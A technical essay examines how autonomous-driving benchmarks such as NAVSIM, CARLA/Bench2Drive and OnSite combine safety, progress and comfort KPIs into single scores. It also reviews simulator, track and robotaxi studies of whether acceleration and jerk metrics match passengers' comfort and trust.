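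The driver model that Geller and colleagues tested could serve as a rough substitute. It slows down for curves to keep lateral acceleration comfortable. At 50 km/h, it does so when the radius is below 128 m, which implies a limit of about 1.5 m/s², half the reference value in the two KPI studies. A car driven this way would score about 2 on the open-ended scale in any tighter curve, so the model's comfort limit is much stricter than a score of 1 requires. But the limit is a program setting that passengers would still have to confirm. Instead of using ratio scores for the model itself, Geller and colleagues put together 13 scenarios with pass/fail criteria, such as a minimum time headway and a maximum lateral acceleration during lane changes.

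The institute also has a real car for testing its software. In *karl*, Busch, Ostendorf and colleagues (2026) describe a Volkswagen van converted for Level 4 research and list studies of user experience and acceptance among its possible uses. They evaluated the van's equipment but not its driving software, and they were still seeking permission to test on public roads.

At least the deceleration KPI would need rethinking for this car. The software brakes through the car's own adaptive cruise control, and Busch and colleagues confirmed in tests that the car stays within the deceleration limits of ISO 15622. The 2023 study took its deceleration reference from the same standard, so the car would score about 1 or better on this KPI however abruptly the software commanded it to brake.

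## Combining several KPIs into one score

A mean score such as the 0.737 for curves can hide two very poor KPIs if the other four are good. Every method of combining KPIs into one number loses information, but only some let a good KPI make up for a bad one. This is called compensation, and it matters most when the bad KPI concerns safety.

### Which rules let a good KPI offset a bad one

Suppose a drive scores 0.9 for comfort, 0.9 for progress and 0.3 for its distance from other vehicles, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

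With equal weights, the weighted mean is 0.7. A gain in one KPI can fully offset a loss in another at a fixed rate, so here raising the comfort score by 0.1 cancels a drop of 0.1 in the distance score. The weights also limit how much a poor result on any one KPI can lower the mean. For a KPI with a weight of 0.1, the limit is 0.1.

The geometric mean of the same three scores is 0.62. If one KPI score halves, another must double to keep the mean unchanged. This becomes harder as the low score approaches zero, and at zero no other score can offset it.

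Taking the worst value gives 0.3, and better values can't compensate for it. The drawback is that a developer who improves the comfort of this drive will see no change in the score.

A product of penalties starts from full marks and multiplies them by a factor below 1 for each fault, so good driving elsewhere on the route can't restore the loss. Different faults can still offset each other when two cars are compared, because a car that runs more red lights can score the same as one that has more collisions.

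Safety gates are pass/fail checks that score 1 or 0. The total is the weighted mean of the remaining KPIs multiplied by each gate's score, so failing one gate reduces it to 0. If distance is a gate, the example drive scores 0 with a pass mark of 0.5 but 0.9 with a pass mark of 0.25, because the small distance then passes and no longer lowers the score.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) multiplies three gates (no at-fault collision, staying on the road and reaching the goal) by a weighted mean of comfort (0.2), alignment with the lane (0.5) and keeping to its centre (0.3). *DriveHierarchy* (2026), a benchmark for driving with vision-language models, instead multiplies scores for route completion, safety and efficiency, so that progress alone cannot make up for unsafe driving. Plain multiplication gives a low score to a drive that is decent throughout, since three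 scores of 0.8 give only 0.51.

### A ranking that depends on the reference value

A further problem with a weighted mean of open-ended ratio scores is that the choice of reference values can change which car ranks higher. Suppose car A peaks at 1.5 m/s² of lateral acceleration and 3.0 m/s² of deceleration, while car B peaks at 3.0 and 1.5 m/s². Two engineers both use a lateral reference of 3 m/s². For deceleration, one uses the cruise-control limit of 3.5 m/s², and the other uses 2 m/s², which is close to how hard drivers usually brake. With equal weights, the two engineers rank the cars in opposite orders.

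| Rule | Deceleration reference 3.5: A, B | Deceleration reference 2: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of open-ended ratios | 1.58, **1.67** | **1.33**, 1.17 |
| Mean of clipped ratios | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.83, **1.00** |
| Geometric mean of open-ended ratios | 1.53, 1.53 | 1.15, 1.15 |
| Worst open-ended ratio | **1.17**, 1.00 | 0.67, **1.00** |

In the first row, B wins with the lenient braking reference and A wins with the strict one. This is perverse, because an engineer who demands gentler braking then prefers the car that brakes twice as hard. The stricter reference cuts every deceleration ratio by 43 per cent. B's ratio is larger, so it falls further, from 2.33 to 1.33, while A's falls from 1.17 to 0.67. The reference value therefore acts as a hidden weight in a mean of open-ended ratios. The two cars tie at a deceleration reference of exactly 3 m/s², and B wins with any higher value.

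Clipping reverses the second result, putting B ahead of A again. B meets both references and scores 1, while A no longer gets extra credit for gentle cornering to offset its braking. With the lenient reference, both cars meet both limits, so clipping gives them both a score of 1.

The geometric mean gives a tie in both columns. For two KPIs it is

√((*r*₁/*m*₁) × (*r*₂/*m*₂)) = √(*r*₁*r*₂) / √(*m*₁*m*₂),

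where *r* is a reference and *m* a measurement. The references appear only in the numerator, which is the same for both cars. Changing one multiplies both scores by the same factor, here √(2/3.5) or 0.76, and leaves the order alone. The cars tie because their measurements have the same product, 4.5. This property depends on leaving the ratios open-ended. With clipping and the strict reference, the geometric means are 0.82 for A and 1.00 for B.

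### The argument over averaging ratios

Computer engineers in the 1980s disagreed about how to combine normalised results into one score. They tested machines on several programs, divided each running time by a reference machine's time for the same program, and averaged the ratios. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, showed that the arithmetic mean could rank the machines differently depending on which one served as the reference. They concluded that normalised results should be averaged with the geometric mean.

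Smith (1988) objected in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* that a consistent ranking can still be wrong. Suppose one machine runs two programs in 1 and 100 seconds, and another runs them in 0.5 and 200 seconds. Their geometric means are equal because the second machine takes half as long on one program and twice as long on the other. But running both programs takes 101 seconds on the first machine and 200.5 on the second. Smith thought a summary should follow the total time, because that is what the user cares about.

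Both arguments apply to driving. The geometric mean prevents an engineer from changing how two cars rank by choosing a convenient reference. It does so by treating halving the lateral acceleration as worth exactly as much as halving the deceleration, and passengers may not agree. Smith's remedy is harder to transfer because it relies on adding up seconds, whereas the sum of peak lateral acceleration and peak deceleration doesn't correspond to anything a passenger experiences. An engineer would first have to convert both peaks into a common unit, such as the share of passengers who complain.

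### NAVSIM's gates and weights

The first version of the NAVSIM benchmark combines five subscores into the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS). For one scene,

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 C) / 12.

The gates are NC (no at-fault collision) and DAC (drivable area compliance, or staying on the part of the road meant for driving). TTC is a pass/fail check on time to collision, EP is ego progress and C is comfort.

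Suppose a car passes every check and has an ego progress of 0.75. Its PDMS is (5 + 3.75 + 2)/12 = 0.90. If it leaves the drivable area, the score is 0 however well it does on the rest. If it fails only the comfort check, it loses 2/12, or 0.17, the same as if its ego progress fell by 0.4. A planner that covers 60 per cent of the reference distance comfortably therefore scores the same as one that covers all of it uncomfortably, provided both pass the other checks.

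The second version uses the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS):

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16.

The new gates are driving direction compliance (DDC) and traffic light compliance (TLC). The weighted mean now also includes lane keeping (LK), and it has two comfort terms instead of one. History comfort (HC) checks the motion along the path, and extended comfort (EC) checks whether consecutive plans agree.

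If the same car now fails only the lane-keeping check, its EPDMS is (3.75 + 5 + 0 + 2 + 2)/16 = 0.80. The benchmark then checks whether the human driver in the recording also scored 0 for lane keeping in that scene, perhaps because of a parked van. If so, the car's lane-keeping result counts as 1 and its total rises to 0.92. This filter prevents the gates and checks from lowering the score for a sensible exception, but also for a human mistake that the planner copies.

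### Penalties in CARLA and Bench2Drive

The driving score of the CARLA simulator's leaderboard, which Bench2Drive also uses, is a product of penalties:

driving score = average over all routes of (percentage of route completed × penalty factors).

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists factors of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light, which are multiplied by the percentage of the route completed. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. A car that breaks down after 42 per cent of the route without any infraction gets the same score.

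Each fault multiplies the score by a factor below one, so the score shrinks quickly on long routes, as Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Software-Hardware Co-Optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*. A car that runs one red light every 5 km scores 70 on a 5 km route and 24 on a 20 km route, although it drives equally badly on both. Finishing a route can also lower the score. If a car has no infractions in the first half and would run two red lights in the second, it scores 50 by stopping halfway and 49 by carrying on. The first problem is smaller in Bench2Drive because its routes are only about 150 m long.

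Scores with the same name are not always comparable, because they may be calculated under different rules. One set of rules multiplies the driving score by 0.70 each time the car drives too slowly. Another, which most recent papers follow, moves slow driving into a separate efficiency score and relaxes the time limit. Wang and colleagues report that the planner Hydra-NeXt scores 65.9 under the first set of rules and 73.9 under the second.

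A car can also get a middling driving score with very little driving ability. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) tested a car that ignores its sensors, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers towards the next point on the route. It scored 48.6 on a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive, close to the scores of two well-known planners, UniAD (53.4) and VAD (52.4). This is partly because the benchmark's controller often replaced a planner's steering with its own. When the researchers prevented this, VAD's score hardly changed but UniAD's fell to 19.8.

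### The OnSite score and its square root

The OnSite competition scores each scenario with the formula

*S* = √*G*_eff × (0.5 *G*_safety + 0.3 *G*_comfort + 0.1 *G*_rule + 0.1 *G*_coord).

Efficiency (*G*_eff) runs from 0 to 100 and the other four scores from 0 to 10, so the maximum *S* is 100. A car that fails the scenario gets an efficiency of 0, which makes *S* zero as well. Otherwise, its efficiency is 30 plus 70 times the ratio of expected to actual travel time, where the expected time assumes a constant speed of 25 km/h.

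In a 250 m scenario with an expected time of 36 seconds, a car that takes 60 seconds has an efficiency of 30 + 70 × 36/60 = 72. If it scores 10 for safety, 9 for comfort, 10 for rules and 8 for coordination with traffic, the bracket equals 9.5 and *S* is √72 × 9.5 = 80.6.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the square root is meant to keep speed from dominating the score. It roughly halves the effect of small changes, so 2 per cent more efficiency raises the score by about 1 per cent. Speed still has a large effect. Finishing six seconds sooner would raise this car's score by about 3 per cent, as much as improving comfort from 9 to a perfect 10.

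The top two teams in the 2025 table show the effect, with the winner scoring 89.44 and the runner-up 89.42. The winner was more efficient (87.4 against 84.6), while the runner-up was better on comfort, rules and coordination. Both had full marks for safety. The winner's rule score of 96 corresponds to six violations over the 15 scenarios, and the runner-up had none. Averaging each team's subscores before applying the formula would have reversed the ranking, giving the runner-up 90.0 and the winner 89.7.

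### Where the weights come from

The OnSite weights come from an expert review that put safety first and comfort next. That order is reasonable, but it doesn't justify giving safety 0.5 and comfort 0.3 rather than 0.4 each. A KPI's weight can also differ from its actual influence on the score. Every car that passes a scenario apparently gets full marks for safety, so the safety weight of 0.5 doesn't help distinguish between passing cars.

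Aghajanzadeh and colleagues trace NAVSIM's weights to PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that also supplies the reference distance for ego progress. PDM-Closed uses weights to choose among its own candidate paths. These weights may be a sensible starting point for a benchmark, but they are not evidence of how much progress should count relative to comfort.

Under the CARLA factors, running two red lights multiplies the score by 0.49 and hitting one pedestrian multiplies it by 0.50, so a car that runs two red lights ranks just below one that hits a pedestrian. Few people would defend that ranking as a judgement about harm. The factors work better as a rough way to penalise any serious fault heavily.

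Ji and colleagues avoid expert judgement by calculating weights from the data, using a method called CRITIC. Each KPI's weight is proportional to

*σ*ᵢ × Σⱼ (1 − |*r*ᵢⱼ|),

where *σ*ᵢ is the standard deviation of the KPI across the systems tested and *r*ᵢⱼ is its correlation with each other KPI. A KPI gets a high weight if it varies a lot and doesn't duplicate the others, which helps against counting one harsh turn several times.

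But a KPI can vary widely between systems without being important. With only two KPIs, the correlation term is the same for both and cancels out. If progress has a standard deviation of 0.20 and comfort one of 0.05, progress gets 80 per cent of the weight, even if every system is almost equally uncomfortable. Adding another system to the test can change all the weights. Because the formula ignores the sign of the correlation, it also treats a KPI that gets worse whenever another improves as a duplicate, although developers need to know about that conflict. Ji and colleagues do not rely on this method alone for safety. After a crash, their formula drops the terms for efficiency, comfort and energy use and keeps only the driving score.

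One can also test weights by checking how well the composite score predicts another measure of driving performance. Wang and colleagues compared eight planners' PDMS with their driving scores on Bench2Drive, where other traffic reacts to the car. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was still 0.90 when they dropped time to collision, comfort and all the weights, leaving NC × DAC × EP. The sum of DAC and EP did equally well.

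NAVSIM's exact weights hardly affect the ranking of these eight planners, partly because the planners' comfort scores are almost identical. The weights may matter more for planners that differ in comfort. Either ranking could still be wrong, since the driving score also contains unexplained numbers.

### What happens when developers optimise the score

Some planners now use the composite score directly to choose a path. PlanWAM, from Xu and colleagues, predicts six subscores for each candidate path and follows the one with the highest predicted PDMS. It has the highest PDMS among the learned planners.

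PlanWAM also has the highest EPDMS among them, 90.9, but its extended comfort is only 70.5, against 87.7 for the older planner DiffusionDrive. Extended comfort is not among the six subscores that PlanWAM predicts, so its selection does not favour a path that agrees with the previous plan. This plausibly explains the low score, though Xu and colleagues did not test it. The 17-point deficit lowers the weighted mean by only about 2 points, which a developer can recover on other subscores.

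Xu and colleagues also report that PlanWAM beats the human drivers in the recordings, whose EPDMS is 90.3. This figure does not fit the human subscores in the same table. Their weighted mean is 94.6, and the gates could lower it by at most about 0.2, so the total should be at least 94.4. The human total probably comes from a different version of the scoring code, so PlanWAM's lead over human drivers is doubtful.

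Concentrating on a gate raises the combined score even more. CLAP-AD, a planning component from Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, chooses the car's speed, and in their NAVSIM test it did so using only a predicted collision score. The EPDMS of the planner they attached it to rose from 31.9 to 38.0 on a set of difficult scenes. In the original recordings, the share of scenes without an at-fault collision rose from 96.6 to 98.8 per cent, while ego progress fell from 84.5 to 78.2 and extended comfort from 76.4 to 37.8. Fewer collisions may well be worth the lost progress and comfort, but a reader who sees only the gain of 6.1 points won't know about those losses.

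A planner can also fit the benchmark's scenarios too closely. PDM-Closed won the 2023 competition on the nuPlan benchmark by scoring 15 candidate paths on rules, progress and comfort, much as the benchmark does. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that following the lane and checking for collisions is enough for a near-perfect nuPlan score. They then selected 1,000 traffic situations with a lot of interaction. With the standard simulated traffic, PDM-Closed scored 24 out of 100 on these, and a combination of PDM-Closed and a learned planner scored 57. The comparison puts PDM-Closed at a severe disadvantage, because it cannot change lanes and the new score is 0 unless the car reaches its goal. But lane changing is a basic skill, and the nuPlan score had barely revealed that PDM-Closed lacked it.

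Wang and colleagues suspect a similar problem with SafeDrive, which has the best collision, road and TTC subscores of their eight planners. It ranks third on PDMS but fifth on Bench2Drive, and they attribute the drop to penalties for overcautious, slow driving. Their own data make this doubtful, because they use the rules that leave slow driving out of the driving score, and SafeDrive has more ego progress than both planners that move ahead of it on Bench2Drive.

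### One number or a profile

The strongest case for a single score is in competitions, which need a winner. Fixing the composite in advance also stops developers from singling out whichever KPI happened to improve. A composite makes the trade-offs explicit, so critics can object to the weight on comfort, for example. Someone who forms an overall impression from nine separate KPIs is also weighting them, but in a way nobody can check.

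Engineers can make a yes-or-no release decision without averaging the KPIs by setting a minimum for each one and releasing the software only if it meets them all. This is the worst-value rule with a separate pass mark for each KPI, and it prevents a smooth ride from compensating for a near miss. A composite score can still help to choose between two versions that both qualify.

A profile is clearly better than a total for finding out what to improve. In the OnSite results, the team in fifth place beat the team in eighth by 85.6 to 81.8, and both passed every scenario. The fifth-placed car was worse on comfort (88 against 94), rules (90 against 98) and coordination (85 against 87), but much more efficient (85 against 73). The totals don't show that the fifth-placed team needs to drive more smoothly and obey the rules, or that the eighth-placed team needs to make quicker progress. Wang and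 colleagues recommend that leaderboards display the subscores prominently.

A profile of separate KPIs can still mislead readers if one of the KPIs is faulty. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's comfort score rewarded cars for standing still. This fault accounted for much of the −0.73 correlation between comfort and driving score across eight planners, which could lead readers to conclude that good driving has to be harsh. When the researchers corrected the comfort score and allowed for differences in speed, they found no sign of a trade-off, though eight planners are too few to rule out a weak one. Keeping the KPIs separate made it possible to find the error.

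## Do the scores match what passengers feel?

Most comfort KPIs rest on the assumption that passengers dislike high acceleration and high jerk. Researchers have tested this by asking people how motion felt in simulators and cars. People do dislike high acceleration, and in one laboratory they objected to values well below those that are given a score of 1. The results for jerk are mixed, and some of what passengers complain about does not appear in the acceleration data.

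### Comfort, perceived safety, trust and use

Comfort is a feeling of ease during the ride. Perceived safety is the rider's sense of how dangerous the situation is, and the rider can overestimate or underestimate the danger. Trust is a belief about the system that affects whether someone will rely on it. Willingness to use is a decision, which also depends on the price, the waiting time and whether the person is in a hurry.

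The scores don't always match what passengers feel. An engineer at Motional, a robotaxi company, told Self Drive News that a car that stops abruptly may be following the rules of the road but "doesn't feel safe". A rider may feel safe in a slow, cautious car and still book a faster one next time.

Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues (2025) recorded comfort and trust separately in *TRUCE-AV*. During two simulated drives, 31 people pressed a lever whenever they felt uncomfortable, and after each event they rated their trust from 1 to 10. The events included a pedestrian crossing the road, an oncoming truck in a tunnel and a sad podcast on the radio. The simulator did not move, so any discomfort came from what people saw and heard, which no acceleration KPI could have measured.

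### How much a metric explains

Researchers often report how well a metric predicts ratings as R², the share of variance explained. Variance is a measure of how much the ratings differ from one another. The formula is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean rating).

Suppose a passenger rates the discomfort of four bends as 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean is 5, and the squared distances from it add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. If a formula using lateral acceleration predicts 3, 4, 6 and 7, its squared errors add up to 2, so R² is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9, or 90 per cent. A formula that predicted 5 every time would have an R² of 0. Adjusted R² penalises each extra metric, because adding even an irrelevant one usually improves the fit a little.

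R² also depends on what else varied in the experiment. If only the motion changes, acceleration can explain most of the differences between ratings. On a road with traffic and roadworks it will explain less, even if each extra metre per second squared bothers people just as much. So a high R² from a laboratory doesn't contradict a low one from a realistic drive.

### Rating pulses of motion with eyes closed

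De Winkel and colleagues ran the most direct test of acceleration limits. They sat 23 university staff and students, one at a time, in the front half of a Toyota Yaris on a moving platform and asked them to keep their eyes closed. The platform then made 136 short movements, covering 34 combinations of shape, peak acceleration and jerk in each of four directions (forward, backward, left and right). Peak acceleration ranged from 0.4 to 2 m/s², and peak jerk went up to 15 m/s³.

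Participants rated the discomfort of each pulse relative to an average pulse, which counted as 100, so 200 meant twice as uncomfortable. Afterwards they wrote down the numbers they would give to seven labels, from "excellent" to "terrible". De Winkel and colleagues used these numbers to convert everyone's ratings to one scale from 1 to 7.

Discomfort rose with peak acceleration for 22 of the 23 participants, by about 2.3 steps on the seven-step scale for each extra 1 m/s². Models fitted separately to each participant had a median adjusted R² of 0.75. Lateral motion was the least comfortable. The table shows the highest peak acceleration for each label, for a smooth pulse with a jerk of 8 m/s³. The study reports the forward values directly and gives the others as offsets, 0.10 m/s² lower for backward motion and 0.25 m/s² lower for lateral motion.

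| Label | Forward (m/s²) | Backward (m/s²) | Lateral (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Very good | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Good | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| So-so | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Bad | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.64 |
| Very bad | 2.12 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

Anything higher counts as "terrible". The forward limit of 2.12 m/s² is an extrapolation, since no pulse peaked above 2 m/s².

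De Winkel and colleagues suggest the upper end of the "so-so" range as the limit of acceptable acceleration. Their forward value of 1.23 m/s² falls within the range of steady accelerations, 1.08 to 1.47 m/s², given as probably acceptable in a 1976 survey of public transport research. The participants were therefore not unusually strict compared with bus and train passengers.

### What a score of 1 felt like

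A car that peaks at 2 m/s² while speeding up scores 1 under the ISO 15622 cruise-control limit that Konthala and colleagues use, but the same peak falls in the "very bad" band in the simulator study. The speed-dependent references that Becker and colleagues use are even more lenient in town. At 10 m/s the reference is 3.3 m/s², so the same acceleration scores 1.67.

The other two acceleration references are further from the participants' labels. The table treats braking as backward motion.

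| KPI | Reference (scores 1) | Label at the reference | Score at the end of "so-so" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up | 2 m/s² | Very bad | 1.6 |
| Braking | 3.5 m/s² | Terrible, by extrapolation | 3.1 |
| Cornering | 3 m/s² | Terrible, by extrapolation | 3.1 |

With clipping, every forward acceleration from "excellent" to the middle of "very bad" scores 1. An open-ended score preserves these differences, but it doesn't make the three KPIs comparable. A car that scores 2 on all of them speeds up at 1 m/s², brakes at 1.75 m/s² and corners at 1.5 m/s². By the participants' labels, that forward acceleration is "so-so", but the braking and cornering are "bad".

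There are good reasons not to apply these labels directly to road driving. The platform could move only about half a metre from its centre and reach 0.81 m/s, so the only smooth pulse that peaked at 2 m/s² lasted about 0.84 seconds, including both speeding up and stopping. Its highest average acceleration over one second is about 0.53 m/s². The standard limits averages, so under its method this pulse would score 2/0.53, or nearly 4. The comparison therefore counts against KPIs that divide the standard's limit by a peak, and much less against the standard itself.

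The participants also could not see a road or traffic that would explain the motion, whereas a passenger who sees a red light ahead knows why the car is slowing down. Some told the researchers that not knowing what would come next was itself uncomfortable.

The 50 m curve also suggests that the labels are too severe for road use. At 36 km/h the lateral acceleration is 2 m/s², which is "terrible" on this scale. To stay within "so-so", the car would have to slow to 25 km/h. Many drivers would find that much too slow, and their passengers do not usually call the ride terrible.

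### Braking in a real car

A test with a real car produced much more favourable ratings. Horn, Rossner and colleagues (2024), in *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving*, put 36 people in the driver's seat of an automated Volkswagen Golf on a closed track, with a safety driver beside them. The car slowed down for two curves, a speed limit sign and a stop sign, using three braking patterns. In one, deceleration rose steadily to 1.0 m/s². The other two, which peaked at 1.0 and 1.5 m/s², imitated a professional chauffeur who released the accelerator, let the car coast for about two seconds and then braked.

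Riders rated their comfort from 1 to 7, and every pattern averaged above 6 in every situation. The simulator study's labels for braking at 1.0 and 1.5 m/s² are "so-so" and "bad". The ratio scores are 3.5 and 2.3, both far above the pass mark, so the ratio matched the riders' ratings better than the labels did in this experiment.

Several differences could account for the gap. The car's display announced each manoeuvre, and its braking built up at 1 m/s³ or less, compared with the 8 m/s³ behind the simulator thresholds. The riders also gave their ratings aloud to an experimenter in the back seat, which may have encouraged politeness. The view of the road seems a weaker explanation, because riders who played a game on a phone gave similar ratings, though they looked at the road only 7 per cent of the time. (They had already been round the track twice, so they knew roughly what to expect.)

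Nearly all riders rated their comfort at the top of the scale, so the ratings could not clearly separate the three patterns. When Horn and colleagues asked for a ranking instead, riders put the chauffeur-like pattern that peaked at 1.0 m/s² first significantly more often than the one that peaked at 1.5 m/s². A clipped ratio gives both patterns a score of 1, so it does not reflect this preference.

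Passengers do not always prefer gentler braking. Horn and colleagues describe an earlier track test in which riders found a gradual, human-like stop with a peak deceleration of 0.81 m/s² less pleasant than a steady one with a peak of 1.35 m/s². Some thought the gradual stop began too early. An open-ended score would still rate the gradual stop higher, at 4.3 compared with 2.6 for the steady one.

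Neither the simulator study nor Horn and colleagues tested anything between 2 and 3.5 m/s², so neither experiment supports the upper part of the range that earns a full score for braking.

### Vibration, shock and single peaks

ISO 2631, the standard that Konthala and colleagues applied at their T-junctions, has separate methods for vibration and shock. The vibration method filters the recorded acceleration to give more weight to the frequencies people are more sensitive to, then takes the root mean square of the result.

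De Winkel and colleagues checked how well this method predicted their participants' ratings. The median adjusted R² was only 0.24, and for a quarter of the participants it was 0.01 or less. The method predicted more discomfort at higher frequencies, but participants reported less. A root mean square also averages a short jolt over the whole recording. When the researchers replaced peak acceleration with the root mean square in their own models, the median R² fell from 0.75 to 0.57.

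The standard's shock method did much better, with a median of 0.61, although it is meant to predict harm to the spine. It filters the signal to imitate the spine's response, raises each peak to the sixth power, adds these up and takes the sixth root. For peaks of 1 and 2 m/s², that gives (1 + 64)^(1/6), or 2.005, so the smaller peak barely changes the result. The method probably did well because its result is close to the peak acceleration, which itself predicted discomfort well.

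For single jolts, then, peak acceleration is a better basis for a KPI than filtered vibration. The experiment doesn't show whether this holds for a whole journey, in which a passenger feels hundreds of small movements and may slowly become motion sick. According to the standard, people may also find the same vibration unacceptable in one situation and exhilarating in another.

### Three driving styles on a winding road

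In a study published online in 2024, Peng and colleagues gave people more to look at. Their 24 participants, all licensed drivers, rode in a moving simulator along a copy of a six-mile British road, past hedges, villages and parked cars. They experienced three driving styles, two recorded from human drivers, one defensive and one aggressive, and a third produced by a planner trained on human driving. Participants rated the comfort of each style from −5 to +5 on 24 sections of road.

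The researchers then took the highest value of each metric in each section except a roundabout and looked for links with the ratings. Lateral acceleration had the largest effect. An increase of one standard deviation lowered the comfort rating by 0.93 points. Longitudinal acceleration had no significant effect, probably because the route had many bends but no sudden stops.

The eight metrics in the model explained 11 per cent of the variance in comfort ratings. That rose to 47 per cent when the model also accounted for who gave the rating and which driving style they were rating. Some people gave higher ratings than others, and some styles were better liked than their peak values would predict. The standard deviation between people was 1.2 points, which was larger than the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in lateral acceleration.

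The 11 per cent figure may be somewhat low. The trained planner sometimes requested accelerations that the simulator could not reproduce, up to 10 m/s², and the researchers had to filter these out. The values in the model may therefore differ from what people felt, which would weaken the links. Summaries other than the peak might also have predicted the ratings better. Even so, a KPI built from these peaks would poorly predict how one person rates one stretch of road.

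The participants also drove the route themselves, so Peng and colleagues could test human driving as a reference. People were more comfortable when the car's speed resembled their own, but also when its lateral jerk differed from their own. A car that copied their steering would therefore not necessarily have made them more comfortable.

### Why more jerk sometimes felt better

In both simulator studies, some kinds of motion became more comfortable as jerk increased. De Winkel and colleagues found that raising the jerk from 1 to 15 m/s³ lowered discomfort by about 0.7 steps on average, a small effect that an extra 0.3 m/s² of acceleration would cancel out. Higher jerk reduced discomfort for 12 participants, increased it for six and had no clear effect on the other five. Peng and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in longitudinal jerk raised the comfort rating by 0.34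 points.

The likely explanation is that the pulses with the most jerk were also the shortest. A smooth pulse with peak acceleration *A* and peak jerk *J* lasts 2π*A*/*J* seconds. With a peak of 1.1 m/s², it lasts 0.86 seconds at a jerk of 8 m/s³ and 0.46 seconds at 15 m/s³. Some participants said the high-jerk pulses were too brief to bother them, while others disliked the stronger kick. De Winkel and colleagues do not rule out that jerk makes a ride worse when duration stays the same.

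This explanation doesn't apply to a late turn into a curve, where the acceleration jumps to 2 m/s² and stays there until the bend ends, so the passenger feels both the jolt and the sustained acceleration after it. Peng and colleagues also left lateral jerk out of their main model because it rose and fell almost exactly with yaw acceleration (how abruptly the car starts to turn), which lowered comfort by 0.57 points per standard deviation. The favourable result for jerk thus applies to speeding up and braking, and abrupt steering probably still deserves a low score.

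Other experiments suggest the opposite, even for braking. Horn and colleagues cite work in which jerk affected comfort more than acceleration did, and a simulator study whose participants disliked a rapid build-up of braking that lasted two seconds. A jerk KPI that accounted for duration would fit these findings better than a reference of 5 m/s³ divided by the peak.

### The same motion with a pedestrian in front

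A passenger's comfort can change even when the car's motion does not. van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, with 32 people in a moving simulator that replayed recordings of a real car. The car went round a right-hand bend and stopped at a stop sign, in either a calm or a dynamic style. In half the runs, a pedestrian crossed in front of it. Apart from the time the car spent waiting, its motion was identical with and without the pedestrian. Participants continuously rated their comfort from 0 to 10 by turning a knob.

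The pedestrian doubled the drop in comfort in the dynamic style but made no significant difference in the calm style. A KPI calculated only from acceleration, jerk or speed would be the same for the dynamic runs with and without the pedestrian. Van Elburg and colleagues attribute the difference in comfort to the consequences of a failure to brake, which are far worse if someone is in the way. Some riders said they trusted the car more when it stopped in good time for the pedestrian in the calm style.

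Time to collision (TTC) is the obvious metric to add, since it accounts for the pedestrian's position. In *A Multimodal Sensor Setup for In Situ Comparison of Driving Dynamics*, Devriendt, Sarrazin and colleagues (2025) drove 23 passengers round a proving ground in three driving styles. In one example of braking behind another car, comfort and TTC fell together. During overtaking, passengers tended to report more stress when TTC was lower. These are only illustrations, without statistical tests, and the responses varied widely.

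Van Elburg and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate comfort from the car's acceleration and the rider's skin conductance, which rises with stress. Adding TTC did not improve the estimates. On test data, the average error was 1.35 points on the ten-point scale without TTC and 1.43 with it. This is weak evidence against TTC, because the network was trained on only a few recordings and the same motions appeared in both training and testing. Another reason to doubt TTC as a measure of comfort is that it does not distinguish a cardboard box from a child at the same distance, as any passenger would.

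Passengers pay attention to following distance even on uneventful drives. In an older study, *How the driver wants to be driven*, Scherer, Dettmann and colleagues interviewed 40 people after simulated automated drives. Following distance came up in 87.5 per cent of the interviews, braking in 77.5 per cent and acceleration in only 27.5 per cent. The simulator did not move, so participants had little reason to mention acceleration. The Aachen roads had no other traffic, so the KPIs used there do not include following distance.

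Facial expressions are not a reliable substitute for asking passengers to rate how dangerous a ride feels. Van Elburg and colleagues ran facial recognition software on 24 riders during the dynamic stop for the pedestrian. Fifteen showed no detectable reaction, and eight of the other nine looked happy.

Trust and perceived safety may also need their own metrics. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) asked 24 drivers to rate them separately after supervising a Level 2 system that sometimes steered towards a motorcycle. The researchers had predicted which metrics would correlate with which ratings. As predicted, drivers felt less understood by the car when they and the software pulled the steering wheel in different directions. But drivers who reacted more slowly felt more in control, the opposite of the prediction.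 The participants were supervising the system, so the results may not apply to passengers.

### Robotaxi riders

Robotaxis let researchers study real passengers in real traffic. In *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) accompanied 30 people on their first ride in a driverless car operated by Pony.ai in Guangzhou. Each ride covered about 15 km in 40 minutes. The riders rated their trust from 1 to 7 every two minutes and described their thoughts aloud throughout.

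Trust rose over the ride for 11 people, fell for one, stayed constant for two and went up and down for the rest. Riders most often attributed a rise to cautious, smooth driving, such as keeping a safe distance or avoiding sharp braking, which is encouraging for KPIs of acceleration and headway. They gave more varied reasons for a fall, including a lane change that made no sense to them, cutting across a bus's path and not slowing down on a hill. A car could do any of these without exceeding an acceleration limit.

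Eleven riders described sudden braking, swerving or abrupt lane changes. These events often startled people, but two riders said they had expected such behaviour from a robotaxi and that it didn't affect their trust. Others liked the cautious driving but said they would not choose the car if they were in a hurry. Ratings of comfort, trust and willingness to use would therefore have differed for the same ride.

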